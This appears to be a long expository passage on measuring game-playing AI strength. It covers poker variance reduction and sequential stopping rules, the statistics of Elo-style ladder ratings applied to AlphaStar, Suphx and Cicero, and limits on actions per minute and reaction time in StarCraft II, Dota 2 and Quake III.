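4. If the interval is narrow enough, the tester can stop. Otherwise, the tester may use this hand to improve the value function for the next one.

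The value function is fixed before each hand begins, so the proof that the corrections average zero still applies even if the function changes between hands. Every adjusted result therefore has the right average, given everything that happened before, and the confidence sequence remains valid. Kim and Sandholm's impossible results came from not fixing the value function beforehand.

Learning during the match reduces the number of hands needed when the starting value function is poor. In simulations of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used in research, the median number of hands needed to reach a margin of ±0.1 chips was 3,078 with a fixed value function based on a random opponent, 2,280 with one that learned the opponent's habits, and 1,786 with the true values.

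Li, Chen and Huang analyzed 71,439 hands of no-limit hold'em that 15 configurations of language-model agents had played against the program GTO Wizard. AIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of 24 to 86, with a median of 54. Under the asymptotic method, the uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as the AIVAT-corrected ones to reach a margin of ±1 big blind per hand. To reach ±0.5, the corrected results needed a median of about 57 hands, while none of the uncorrected series reached that margin in the 4,028 to 5,000 hands available.

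These margins are very wide. Professionals consider an edge of 50 mbb/hand sizable, and one big blind per hand (1,000 mbb/hand) is 20 times that. Narrowing the margin from ±500 to ±50 mbb/hand would take roughly a hundred times as many hands, so a close comparison between two strong players would still need thousands of hands.

The saving almost disappears under the exact method, where the uncorrected results needed only 1.37 times as many hands as the corrected ones. The reason is that this method has to allow for the largest result a hand could possibly produce, even if no such hand has come up. If no result can exceed B in either direction, the margin after t hands is at least

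4B × ln(2/0.05) / t

no matter how small the variance is. The players had stacks of 200 big blinds, so B was 200. Reaching a margin of ±1 big blind therefore takes at least 2,951 hands, and removing luck can't shorten that. The figure of 1.37 isn't fully guaranteed either, because a correction can push a result beyond the size of the stacks, and nobody has proved a limit for the corrected results in this game. In Leduc hold'em, Li, Chen and Huang did prove a limit, but it was 117 chips, nine times the most a player can actually win or lose in a hand.

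The faster asymptotic method produces more false positives than a 95% confidence level should allow. Li, Chen and Huang shifted the results so that the true edge was zero, drew new sequences of hands from them at random, and checked continuously for a difference. The false positive rate averaged 7.1% over corrected and uncorrected results together, but it was 12.4% for corrected results alone, so the rate for uncorrected results was about 2%. The rate for corrected results is probably higher because they can look precise after a few dozen hands, before any of the rare hands with large errors have appeared. In Leduc hold'em, after the researchers had tuned the method on separate simulations, it wrongly excluded the true value in at most 8 of 400 runs. A tester should run a similar check before using the method for another game.

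Ordinary intervals do far worse under the same conditions. In a simulated leaderboard, 2,000 entries with a true edge of zero each played up to 5,000 hands. Each match stopped the first time the usual 95% interval excluded zero, with checks after every hand from the 30th onward. This produced false claims of an edge, positive or negative, for 1,227 entries (61%), half of them within 59 hands. The asymptotic interval excluded zero at only one of those stopping points. But when the asymptotic method ran for the full 5,000 hands with its own stopping rule, it falsely showed an edge for 10.4% of the entries.

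It also detected an added edge of 100 mbb/hand in 81% of the entries within 5,000 hands, after a median of about 960. With an added edge of 200 mbb/hand, it detected the edge in all of them, after a median of 173. The simulation drew each hand independently, so it does not cover opponents who adapt or agents whose play changes during a session.

Li, Chen and Huang recommend that anyone who stops a match early publish the adjusted result of every hand played, the stopping rule, the first hand at which stopping was allowed, and the settings used to calculate the interval. Another researcher can then recalculate, without playing more hands, the interval at the point where the match ended.

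## Inferring strength from online ladder ratings

Testers can shorten a match by removing luck or stopping early, but they still have to find strong players willing to play. Online ladders, which rank the people who play a game on a website or game server, already have such players. Software pairs players of similar strength and gives each a ladder rating, a number that summarizes their results against a pool of rated opponents. A program with an account can play hundreds of people in a few weeks, and its rating shows where it stands in the pool. How much this proves depends on how precise the rating is and who is in the pool.

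### What a rating gap predicts

Most ladder ratings descend from the system that Arpad Elo developed for chess. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average level. The expected score then depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings. In the version now in common use, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

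1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the higher-rated player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The size of a rating point is inherited from an older system. The US Chess Federation already sorted its players into classes 200 points wide, and Arpad Elo kept that width, according to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). Elo's predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

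After an event, the system compares each player's score with the expected score:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

In one of Elo's examples, the grandmaster Lajos Portisch entered a 1975 tournament with a rating of 2635. His 15 opponents averaged 2527, so his expected score was 9.75 points. He scored 10.5 and, with K set to 10, gained 7.5 rating points. A large K makes a rating follow real improvement faster but also fluctuate more with luck. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most other players and 10 for those who have reached 2400.

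The Elo formula leaves out anything specific to the game, such as who moves first. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compared the formula's predictions with a database of about 2.1 million games. White scored about 0.04 points per game more than predicted, similar to the effect of a 35-point rating advantage.

### The standard error of a rating

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of games, so it has a standard error. Suppose a program plays n games against opponents of equal strength, whose ratings are known exactly, and wins a share p of them. Solving Elo's formula for the rating gap gives

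D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Near p = 0.5, this curve rises by 400/(ln 10 × 0.25) ≈ 695 points for each unit of p, so one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points. The standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n. Multiplying the two gives

standard error of the rating ≈ 695 × 0.5/√n ≈ 347/√n

| Games | Standard error (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63 | ±124 |
| 60 | 45 | ±88 |
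| 90 | 37 | ±72 |
| 1,000 | 11 | ±22 |

Readers can easily mistake a standard error for a 95% interval. If a developer reports a rating of 2,000 ± 45 after 60 games and the 45 is a standard error, the range contains the true rating only about 68% of the time. The 95% interval is almost twice as wide.

Elo's book gives smaller errors, 51.6 points for 30 games and 36.5 for 60. These equal 283/√n, which would be correct if each game showed exactly how much better one player had performed than the other, but a win or a loss shows less than that. Elo considered 30 games enough for an established rating, partly because his table gives a 95% chance that such a rating is within 100 points of the true one. With a standard error of 63, the chance is about 89%. Draws reduce the error, as they do in a match.

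Lopsided games make a rating estimate less precise. If the program beats its opponents with probability p, the standard error after n games is 174/√(n × p(1 − p)) Elo points. At a 90% win rate, the program needs almost three times as many games as it would against equals to reach the same precision. A program that wins every game has no finite rating under the Elo formula, and FIDE's table counts a perfect score as a gap of 800 points.

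### Glicko, TrueSkill and match-making ratings

Under Elo's system, a rating from 15 games looks the same as one from 1,500. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) calls this the system's fundamental weakness. Glickman's own system, Glicko, gives each player a rating and a "ratings deviation", which measures how uncertain the rating is. *Glicko-Boost* explains that players with a large deviation usually see their ratings change a lot after a game, while their opponents' ratings change little. Glicko-2 adds a measure of volatility, which rises when a player's results become erratic. Lichess, a chess site, gives the 95% interval as the rating plus or minus twice the deviation, so a rating of 1,800 with a deviation of 50 means a range of 1,700 to 1,900.

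TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for its Xbox games, also works for teams and for games with many players. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes each player's skill with a bell curve. A newcomer's curve has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. The leaderboard shows the mean minus three standard deviations, which is 0 at the start, so players reach the top only after enough good results to make their skill fairly certain. In an example from Microsoft, the winner of an eight-player match between newcomers moves to a mean of 36.8 and a standard deviation of 5.7, which raises the displayed number to about 19.5. Researchers who want to claim that a program is superhuman could likewise report the low end of the program's estimated skill range.

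Microsoft estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 one-on-one games to rate a player, and up to three times as many in practice. That is enough to find the player a fair opponent, but a rating based on 12 games has a standard error of 100 Elo points.

Blizzard uses a match-making rating, or MMR, to rate players of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies in real time. The difference in strength that one MMR point represents matters for interpreting the best-known ladder trial of an AI.

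### AlphaStar's 360 games

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind entered its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, on the European ladder of Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. The program played under anonymous accounts, with limits on its speed and its view of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports results for three versions. Each version had a separate agent for each of the game's three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies.

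| Version | Training | Games per race | Total games | Position among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | imitation of human games | 30 | 90 | above 84% |
| Mid | plus 27 days of play against other agents | 60 | 180 | top 0.5% |
| Final | plus 44 days of play against other agents | 30 | 90 | above 99.8% |

The trial therefore had 360 games, but only 90 of them tested the version behind the headline, and those 90 covered three different agents.

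*Reporting Summary* (Vinyals, 2019) bases its sample size on advice from Blizzard and professional players, who thought 60 games would be enough to rate a new professional-level player with an uncertainty below 50 MMR. Whether 60 games is enough depends on the MMR scale. In Blizzard's model, a player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability Φ(D/568), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. A 200-point gap gives a 64% chance of winning in MMR and 76% in Elo. It takes about 400 MMR to reach 76%, so one Elo point is worth about two points of MMR.

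The standard error is also about twice as large, at roughly 712/√n, or 130 MMR for 30 games, 92 for 60 and 75 for 90. Getting it below 50 would take about 200 games against equal opponents. The consultants may have been thinking of Battle.net's own uncertainty value, whose minimum corresponds to 40 MMR in the model, but the results of 60 games can't determine a rating that precisely.

The final version of AlphaStar won 61 of its 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. A forum thread, *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), uses the replays DeepMind released to break down the record by race. The standard errors below treat each agent's opponents as equally strong.

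| Race | Wins | Exact 95% interval for the win rate | Rating (MMR) | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 65% to 94% | 6,275 | 155 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 41% to 77% | 6,048 | 130 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 41% to 77% | 5,835 | 130 |

The Terran and Zerg agents had the same record but ratings 213 points apart, because the Terran agent met stronger opponents. The Protoss agent's lead over the Terran agent is only about one standard error, so the ratings don't show which was better. Results for particular match-ups rest on even fewer games. The Protoss agent won all of its games against Terran players, but it played only four.

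DeepMind gave the final version's accounts starting ratings drawn from the estimates for the mid version, so that they met strong opponents immediately. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the published ratings separately, by finding the MMR that made the observed wins and losses most likely. The mid version's rating therefore affected which opponents the final version met more than it affected the final numbers. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* describes the final rating as a continuation of the earlier one, which is true of the accounts but not of the published ratings. Vinyals and colleagues checked their formula on the last 200 matches of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional on their team, and got 6,334, against the 6,336 that Battle.net reported. This shows that the formula reproduces Blizzard's ratings, but not that 30 games are enough.

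### Why "above 99.8%" is not superhuman

Even with a standard error of 150 MMR, AlphaStar was clearly a very strong player. But the comparison group was the roughly 90,000 people who had played enough in recent months to have a place in a European league, and the top 0.2% of them is 180 people. A percentile hardly distinguishes between those 180, since climbing from 180th place to first would raise a player's percentile by only 0.2 percentage points.

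AlphaStar's ratings put it below the best human players. Its best race was rated about 60 MMR lower than Wünsch, who was not the best player in the world. The European ladder also leaves out most players in South Korea, which has dominated the game for two decades (Gong, 2019, *Where's AlphaStar?*). Blizzard's highest league, Grandmaster, is open to the top 200 players in each region (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*), so a program can reach it without being able to beat any of the top ten.

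DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) claims "Grandmaster level", which the evidence supports. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, went further, telling Scientific American that he had not expected AI to become "essentially" superhuman at StarCraft II so quickly. In the same article, Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland said AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level", which fits the ladder results better.

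### How players found the anonymous accounts

According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, AlphaStar played anonymously so that its opponents would use their usual mix of strategies. Players could opt in to the experiment but wouldn't know which games were against the program.

By late July, players on Reddit had picked out three suspicious accounts whose names were strings of capital I's and lowercase L's, which look almost identical in the game. Gong reports that two of the accounts had won 53 of their 60 games and the third had won 52. Replays showed no use of control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that skilled players use to select units. According to Scientific American, players also noticed that the three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Korzekwa describes how a Dutch streamer, Lowko, became suspicious when an opponent lifted its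 buildings into the air after it had clearly lost. After winning, Lowko watched the replay and found odd behavior throughout.

The number of games matches the 60 per race that the mid version played. If these were its accounts, it won 88% of its games, while the stronger final version won only 68%. The mid version began with unranked accounts and played weaker opponents on the way up, which is why a ladder win rate means little without the opponents' ratings.

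Vinyals and colleagues write that anonymity failed after 50 games, and that they stopped evaluating the mid version of AlphaStar while its rating was still rising. Its published rating may therefore be too low. For the final version, DeepMind switched between several accounts.

Losing anonymity can bias a rating in either direction. An opponent who recognizes the program can try strategies it handles badly, which lowers its rating, or can experiment out of curiosity and lose a game that a serious player would have won, which raises it. Most players seem to have recognized AlphaStar only from replays after the game, so the effect on the games already played was probably small. The larger risk was that people would study the replays before playing it again.

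Even a perfectly blind trial would not have directly measured how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own conditions. The ratings estimate how well AlphaStar does against strangers who have not prepared for it.

### Suphx in mahjong and Cicero in Diplomacy

Luck makes ladder ratings harder to interpret because it brings players' ratings closer together. Herbrich and colleagues found that games of chance, such as single games of backgammon, have a narrow range of skill levels on Xbox Live, while realistic racing games have a wide one.

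Luck plays a large part in mahjong, in which four players draw tiles from a shuffled set. Equal players finish in an average place of 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 places. A player whose true average is 2.4 needs about 1,000 games for an 80% chance of showing that the edge is real. Microsoft's mahjong program Suphx played more than 5,000 games on Tenhou, a popular Japanese site, so luck is not a serious objection to its result. In 2020 its developers reported a "stable rank" of 8.74 dan, an estimate of where its rank would settle if it kept finishing in each place as often as it had in those games. They placed it above 99.99% of the site's ranked players.

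The weakness of the Suphx result is the opponents it faced. Tenhou reserved its top room for humans, so Suphx played in the room below. Its rank shows that it did extremely well against very good players, but the best players usually played each other in the top room.

Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. In 2022 it played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. The seven players split the points in each game, so the average share is about 14%. Cicero averaged 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

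Forty games are enough to show that Cicero was better than average, but not by how much. If every game had ended with one player taking all the points, the standard error of Cicero's average would have been about 7 percentage points, and the 95% interval would have run from about 12% to 39%. The true interval is narrower because players often share the points. Cicero came second among the 19 participants with at least five games, but 40 games can't establish whether it was better than the best people in the league, and Meta described its play only as "human-level".

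### When strength is not a single number

Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill represent skill as one number, so if one player is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. This is not true of many games. Suppose style A beats style B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. If the three styles are equally common, everyone wins half their games and gets the same rating. The ratings then predict a 50% win rate between any two styles, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

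The rating also depends on which styles are popular. If 80% of B's opponents play style C and 20% play A, B wins 62% of its games. If the shares are reversed, B wins 38%. A system that gives all the opponents the same rating would rate B about 170 Elo points higher in the first pool, although B plays the same way in both.

A single rating can mispredict results when one player's strategy counters another's. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a player rated 1300 who consistently beats one rated 1500 for this reason, although Elo's formula would give the lower-rated player a 24% chance. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) keeps the single rating but adds categories that record which kinds of player tend to beat which. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a method whose ratings stay the same when someone adds copies of an existing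 player to the pool.

These corrections may matter less for predicting ordinary games than the examples suggest. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that most of the real games it examined violated Elo's assumptions, but that Elo still often predicted results better than more complicated systems. One reason is that more complicated systems have more parameters to estimate from the same number of games. But when judging whether an AI is superhuman, the rare opponent with the right counter-strategy matters more than average prediction accuracy.

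AlphaStar's training gives an idea of how common such opponents can be. DeepMind trained the main agents alongside "exploiters", agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Among the almost 900 resulting players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, with win rates of at least 70% at each step. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. A single rating therefore described the main agents fairly well when they played each other, but it could not be used to predict their results against a specialist. Ladder players who meet an anonymous account only once have little chance to learn its weaknesses.

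### Drifting pools and weak opponents

A rating compares a player with a particular pool at a particular time. In March 2024, FIDE raised the ratings of most chess players below 2000 (FIDE, *New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). Each player gained 40% of the distance to 2000, so a player rated 1500 moved to 1700 without playing a game (TarjeiJS, *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*). FIDE wanted to undo years of deflation, in which improving young players had taken points from established ones. A program that had matched humans rated 1500 the year before would have looked weaker than it was if that rating were compared with the new ones.

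The ratings of separate groups of players can also drift apart. The average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and Otto Milvang, a critic of the change, argued that nobody could tell how much of that gap reflected a difference in strength. Players in the two countries rarely meet, so few games link the two sets of ratings. The same problem affects any program that earns its rating on one server and is then compared with players on another.

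The strongest players on a ladder also have few equals to play, and games against much weaker opponents can distort their ratings. FIDE used to treat any rating gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400. This set the stronger player's expected score at 92%, so a top player with K = 10 gained 0.8 points for each win, however weak the opponent. A hundred such wins would add 80 points. FIDE removed the cap for players rated 2650 or above in October 2025, according to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025). A program could exploit a rule like this far more easily than a person, because it can play around the clock.

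Without the cap, easy wins no longer inflate the rating, but they provide very little information. A program with an expected score of 99% needs about 25 times as many games to reach the same precision as it would against equals. A program far better than everyone on the ladder will therefore have a high rating with a wide margin of error, and more games against the same people will narrow that margin only slowly.

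### Ratings above every human

Testers rate programs that no human can challenge by having them play each other. The ratings of about 3700 for the best chess engines come from such games. These ratings are connected to human ratings only through older, weaker programs that played people.

Such a chain can show that the latest program is stronger than its predecessors, but the size of its lead over humans depends on the formula used to relate ratings to expected scores. The best engines are rated roughly 850 points above the best humans. At that gap, the common version of Elo's formula predicts that the human will score about 0.7 points in 100 games, while Elo's original version, which uses a bell curve, predicts about 0.13. The two versions agree closely when players are similar in strength, so games between neighboring programs on the chain provide little evidence about which is right. The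 engine is far better under either version, but any exact figure for the gap relies on an assumption that has never been tested in games against people.

If a chain of ratings has no link to human players, it can't show how a program compares with them. Vinyals and colleagues rated AlphaStar's training agents on their own Elo scale, which sets the "Elite" bot, the strongest of the game's standard built-in opponents they used, at 0. A rating of 1500 on that scale isn't comparable to a chess rating of 1500. Games between programs also don't test strategies that only people use, so the top-rated program can still have a weakness that a human would find.

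## Limits on speed: actions per minute and reaction time

In chess or Go, a program that thinks faster than a person still makes only one move per turn. In StarCraft II, both players can give commands at any moment, so a player who can give twice as many useful commands during a battle has an advantage even if the opponent has an equally good plan. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act when it put the program on the European ladder in 2019. According to Scientific American, critics had called an earlier version's wins over two professionals unfair because the program had superhuman speed and precision.

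### Why speed wins games

StarCraft players distinguish "macro", running the economy and building an army, from "micro", controlling individual units in a fight. Micro depends heavily on speed. A player with a smaller army can win a battle by pulling damaged units back before they die and aiming every attack at the weakest enemy, but each of these moves takes a separate command. Blizzard designed the game for people, who can give only a few commands a second. Vinyals and colleagues argue that removing the physical limits on a player changes the nature of the game.

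Speed alone doesn't make a strong program, however. Before AlphaStar, the best StarCraft programs could carry out tens of thousands of actions per minute, but none had beaten a professional or even a high-level casual player. The dispute over AlphaStar was about how much of its success came from speed.

### What APM counts

The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player gives each minute. It counts every command equally, even those that have no effect. Many players repeat the same order several times, or switch back and forth between groups of units without telling them to do anything.

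Korzekwa, who analyzed AlphaStar's games for the research group AI Impacts, played one match against the game's built-in opponent normally and another with as many unnecessary key presses as he could manage. His APM rose from 50 to 130, and he thought the two matches went about equally well.

Even useful actions vary in difficulty. Korzekwa describes a ten-second stretch in which Serral, then a top player, reached 600 APM. He made about a third of those actions by holding down a key that repeats the order to produce a unit. Such a stretch is much easier than making 100 separate clicks in ten seconds, each on a different target.

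Effective APM (EPM) is meant to exclude actions that do nothing. It is a better measure than raw APM, but it depends on the rule for which actions count, so two counters can give different results for the same game.

### Ten wins in December 2018

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against professionals in private. On December 12, 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, and a week later, after more training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. All ten games took place on one map, with both sides playing Protoss, and a different AlphaStar agent played each game. TLO was not at his best because he specializes in Zerg, but DeepMind considered MaNa, a Protoss specialist, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

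DeepMind announced the results on January 24, 2019, with evidence that AlphaStar had not won through speed. The program averaged 277 APM in these matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, both in large-scale strategy and in controlling its units.

Five days later, DeepMind added a clarification to its chart, explaining that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys and a particular way of assigning units to groups. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

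AlphaStar had a loose speed limit in these matches. It could take up to 50 actions in any five seconds (600 APM), with lower limits over longer periods, down to 300 APM over a full minute. DeepMind based these numbers on human play, but human totals include many actions that do nothing. AlphaStar also wasted some actions, because it had learned to repeat some commands by imitating people, but the cap still allowed it to use all 50 on useful commands in a fight.

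### What happened during the fights

The second game against MaNa shows why the average was misleading. AlphaStar averaged about 180 APM and MaNa about 270. Over their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 and MaNa 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when he was switching repeatedly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. It was moving units into MaNa's base, concentrating its fire, lifting enemy units off the ground to disable them, and still giving a few orders to its own base.

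To find out how fast people can play in a fight, Korzekwa measured the fastest five-second periods in 15 tournament games between professionals and compared them with those in AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

| Five-second APM | Professionals | AlphaStar against MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks during combat | mostly 200 to 350 | above 400 in 14 cases |
| Lowest combat peak in a game the player won | 215 | just under 500 |

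Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM, so their overall peaks looked as fast as AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's fast actions were also perfectly accurate, because it sent coordinates and unit identifiers directly to the game instead of using a mouse.

Short bursts of fast play have little effect on a program's average APM. Suppose a program plays a ten-minute game at a steady 150 APM, except during ten five-second fights, when it plays at 500 APM. Its average is only about 179 APM, well below that of a typical professional. Similarly, an average reaction time of 350 milliseconds may include many much faster responses.

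Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced its match against MaNa, and that the program probably won through speed. But he also thought that the question was harder to answer than many critics believed, and he listed several weaknesses in his own analysis:

- He chose players whom StarCraft fans on Reddit considered exceptionally fast, so his sample may not represent professionals in general.
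- He decided by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he was not an expert on the game.
- His software sometimes recorded events a few seconds too early or too late, which matters when each period lasts only five seconds.
- The fastest human peaks in combat often included orders to produce new units, and he could not cleanly separate these from the orders that controlled the fight.

The first and last of these probably make people look faster in combat than they usually are, so correcting for them would widen the gap with AlphaStar. The second and third could shift the results in either direction. Korzekwa was not confident that any professional had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat, excluding unnecessary actions and production orders.

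There is fairly strong evidence that AlphaStar fought faster than MaNa could, but much weaker evidence that it would have lost without this advantage, because it had also built a good army and chosen when to attack. Nobody replayed the match with a lower cap on AlphaStar's actions per minute, which would be needed to tell whether speed or strategy explains the win.

### The limits in the 2019 version

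After consulting professional players and Blizzard employees, DeepMind limited the version that played on the ladder to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. This is a rate of 264 per minute, less than half the rate the December agents could reach over five seconds. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, that DeepMind also set limits over longer periods to keep the average reasonable.

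AlphaStar also had two delays. It took about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action, and it decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average after 370 milliseconds but sometimes after several seconds. If every gap between looks were exactly 370 milliseconds, a surprise would come halfway through a gap on average, and AlphaStar would respond about 295 milliseconds after the surprise. The true average is longer because the gaps vary and a surprise is more likely to fall in a long one.

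Vinyals and colleagues compared the program's effective actions per minute with those of human players on Battle.net, as the game itself counts them:

| Race | Player | Average | Exceeded 0.1% of the time | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
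| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

On this measure, AlphaStar was slightly faster than people on average, but its peaks were much lower. A human peak of 4,166 actions per minute is 69 per second, which nobody can do with separate key presses. It probably came from holding down a key, which can repeat more than 100 times a second on some computers. Staying below the human maximum therefore proves very little, especially for Zerg. The figures also don't distinguish fights from quiet periods, which was the main problem with the averages from December.

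AlphaStar's APM peaks above 264, even though it could take only 22 actions in five seconds, which is 264 per minute. Vinyals and colleagues warn that converting the program's actions into the game's APM is not simple. Readers can't compare a program's APM cap with a professional's APM unless they know how each was counted.

TLO, who had lost 5–0 in December, said that the new version's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that the games felt very fair. He had by then joined DeepMind's team and co-authored the paper, so his opinion is informed but not independent. MaNa, whom the team also thanks for his advice, told Vice (*DeepMind's 'Starcraft II' AI Is Now Better Than 99.98% of Human Players*) that the caps and camera limits made for compelling games, although he could still spot weaknesses.

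TLO also told Rock Paper Shotgun that the program's style had been "a little bit degenerate" before DeepMind tightened the limits. It had often relied on one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack. Soon after the change, he saw it try a wider range of strategies.

### How strength changed with the cap

DeepMind tested this effect by training agents under different caps and measuring each agent's strength in 11,000 games against a fixed set of other agents. The ratings are on DeepMind's internal Elo scale, and a cap of 100% is the one AlphaStar used.

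| Cap | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| no cap | 1,392 |

Halving the cap made a difference of only 4 points, which is within the margin of error. Cutting it to a quarter made agents 121 points weaker, a smaller change than the 153 points that DeepMind gained in a similar test by adding the first group of exploiters. Agents with looser caps were also weaker, which surprised Vinyals and colleagues. They suggest that these agents may have spent their training refining their control of units in battle instead of learning a wider range of strategies. This fits TLO's impression.

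These results suggest that the 2019 method did not depend on speed near the limit that DeepMind chose. They don't settle the argument about the match with MaNa, because the December agents came from a different training run. The experiment also used only one map, one race and shorter training, and the opponents were programs. A human who makes mistakes under pressure might suffer more from a fast opponent than another program would.

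The 2019 version rated below the best professionals on the ladder, but the stricter cap on its actions may not be the reason, because it also had a restricted camera and had to play all three races.

### Reaction time in Dota 2 and Quake III

Other developers limited reaction time more than the number of actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a game between teams of five players who each control one hero. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the program acted on every fourth frame, so each hero could take up to 7.5 actions per second, or 450 per minute, with no stricter limit during fights.

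OpenAI Five processed each observation while the game continued, so its action took effect one step, or four frames, later. Because an unexpected event could happen at any point within a step, the program could respond five to eight frames after it (167 to 267 milliseconds), or about 217 milliseconds on average.

Berner and colleagues compare this with a human reaction time of 250 milliseconds in controlled experiments, and note that people are probably slower during a real game. OpenAI Five therefore reacted somewhat faster than people do in a laboratory, and probably much faster than its opponents did while watching a crowded screen. The delay brought the program closer to human speed and reduced the computation needed for training. OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 with this one setting, so the result doesn't show how the program would have done with slower reactions.

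*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) compared the reaction times of DeepMind's agents and human players in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. They played Capture the Flag, in which teams steal each other's flags and "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. When an opponent came into view, the agents took 258 milliseconds to respond and the humans took 559. The agents also hit their target 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans, although people were better at long range.

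Jaderberg and colleagues then made the agents' aim about as inaccurate as a human's. The agents won less often, but still more often than people did. This was a demanding test because the agents had learned to play with better aim and were not retrained.

In a later study, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained new *Capture the Flag* agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured and recovered flags more often, so their advantage seems to have come from something other than quick shooting. Professional testers looking for weaknesses won 30% of their games against the delayed agents, compared with 25% against the original ones. Telling those two rates apart would take more than 1,000 games against each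 version.

The delays in these projects are hard to compare because they measure different things:

| Program | What the number measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | average time from observing the game to acting | 350 ms |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | processing time, plus an average gap of 370 ms between looks | 110 ms |
| OpenAI Five | time from a surprise to the earliest possible action | 167–267 ms |
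| Quake III agents, 2018 | measured response to an opponent coming into view | 258 ms |
| Quake III agents, 2019 | added delay before the agent sees anything | 267 ms |

The two Quake III numbers are almost the same, but the second is a delay added to the time the agent already needs to respond. If the two add up, the delayed agents would respond to a new opponent in about 525 milliseconds, close to the 559 measured for people. A program that responds in 258 milliseconds is about as fast as a person in a laboratory test, where reaction time is 250 milliseconds, but more than twice as fast as people in the game itself. Testers should therefore measure people and programs on the same event in the same game.

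### How to set a cap

A tester who wants to limit a program to human speed can take the following steps before the match.

1. **Choose one way to count.** The tester should run the same counter over human and program games, leaving out repeated commands and counting a held key as one action. The program's limit should use this count too.
2. **Measure people in the phase that decides games.** In StarCraft this means fights. The tester should record the fastest periods of strong players during combat, separately from the fast but harmless clicking early in the game.
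3. **Use short and long windows together.** A limit of 22 actions per five seconds would still let a program take all 22 in a single second. A one-second limit prevents this, and a one-minute limit stops the program from acting at its peak speed throughout the game.
4. **Choose a typical peak over the maximum.** One held key or recording error can produce a huge maximum. The median of the strong players' combat peaks is much harder to distort.
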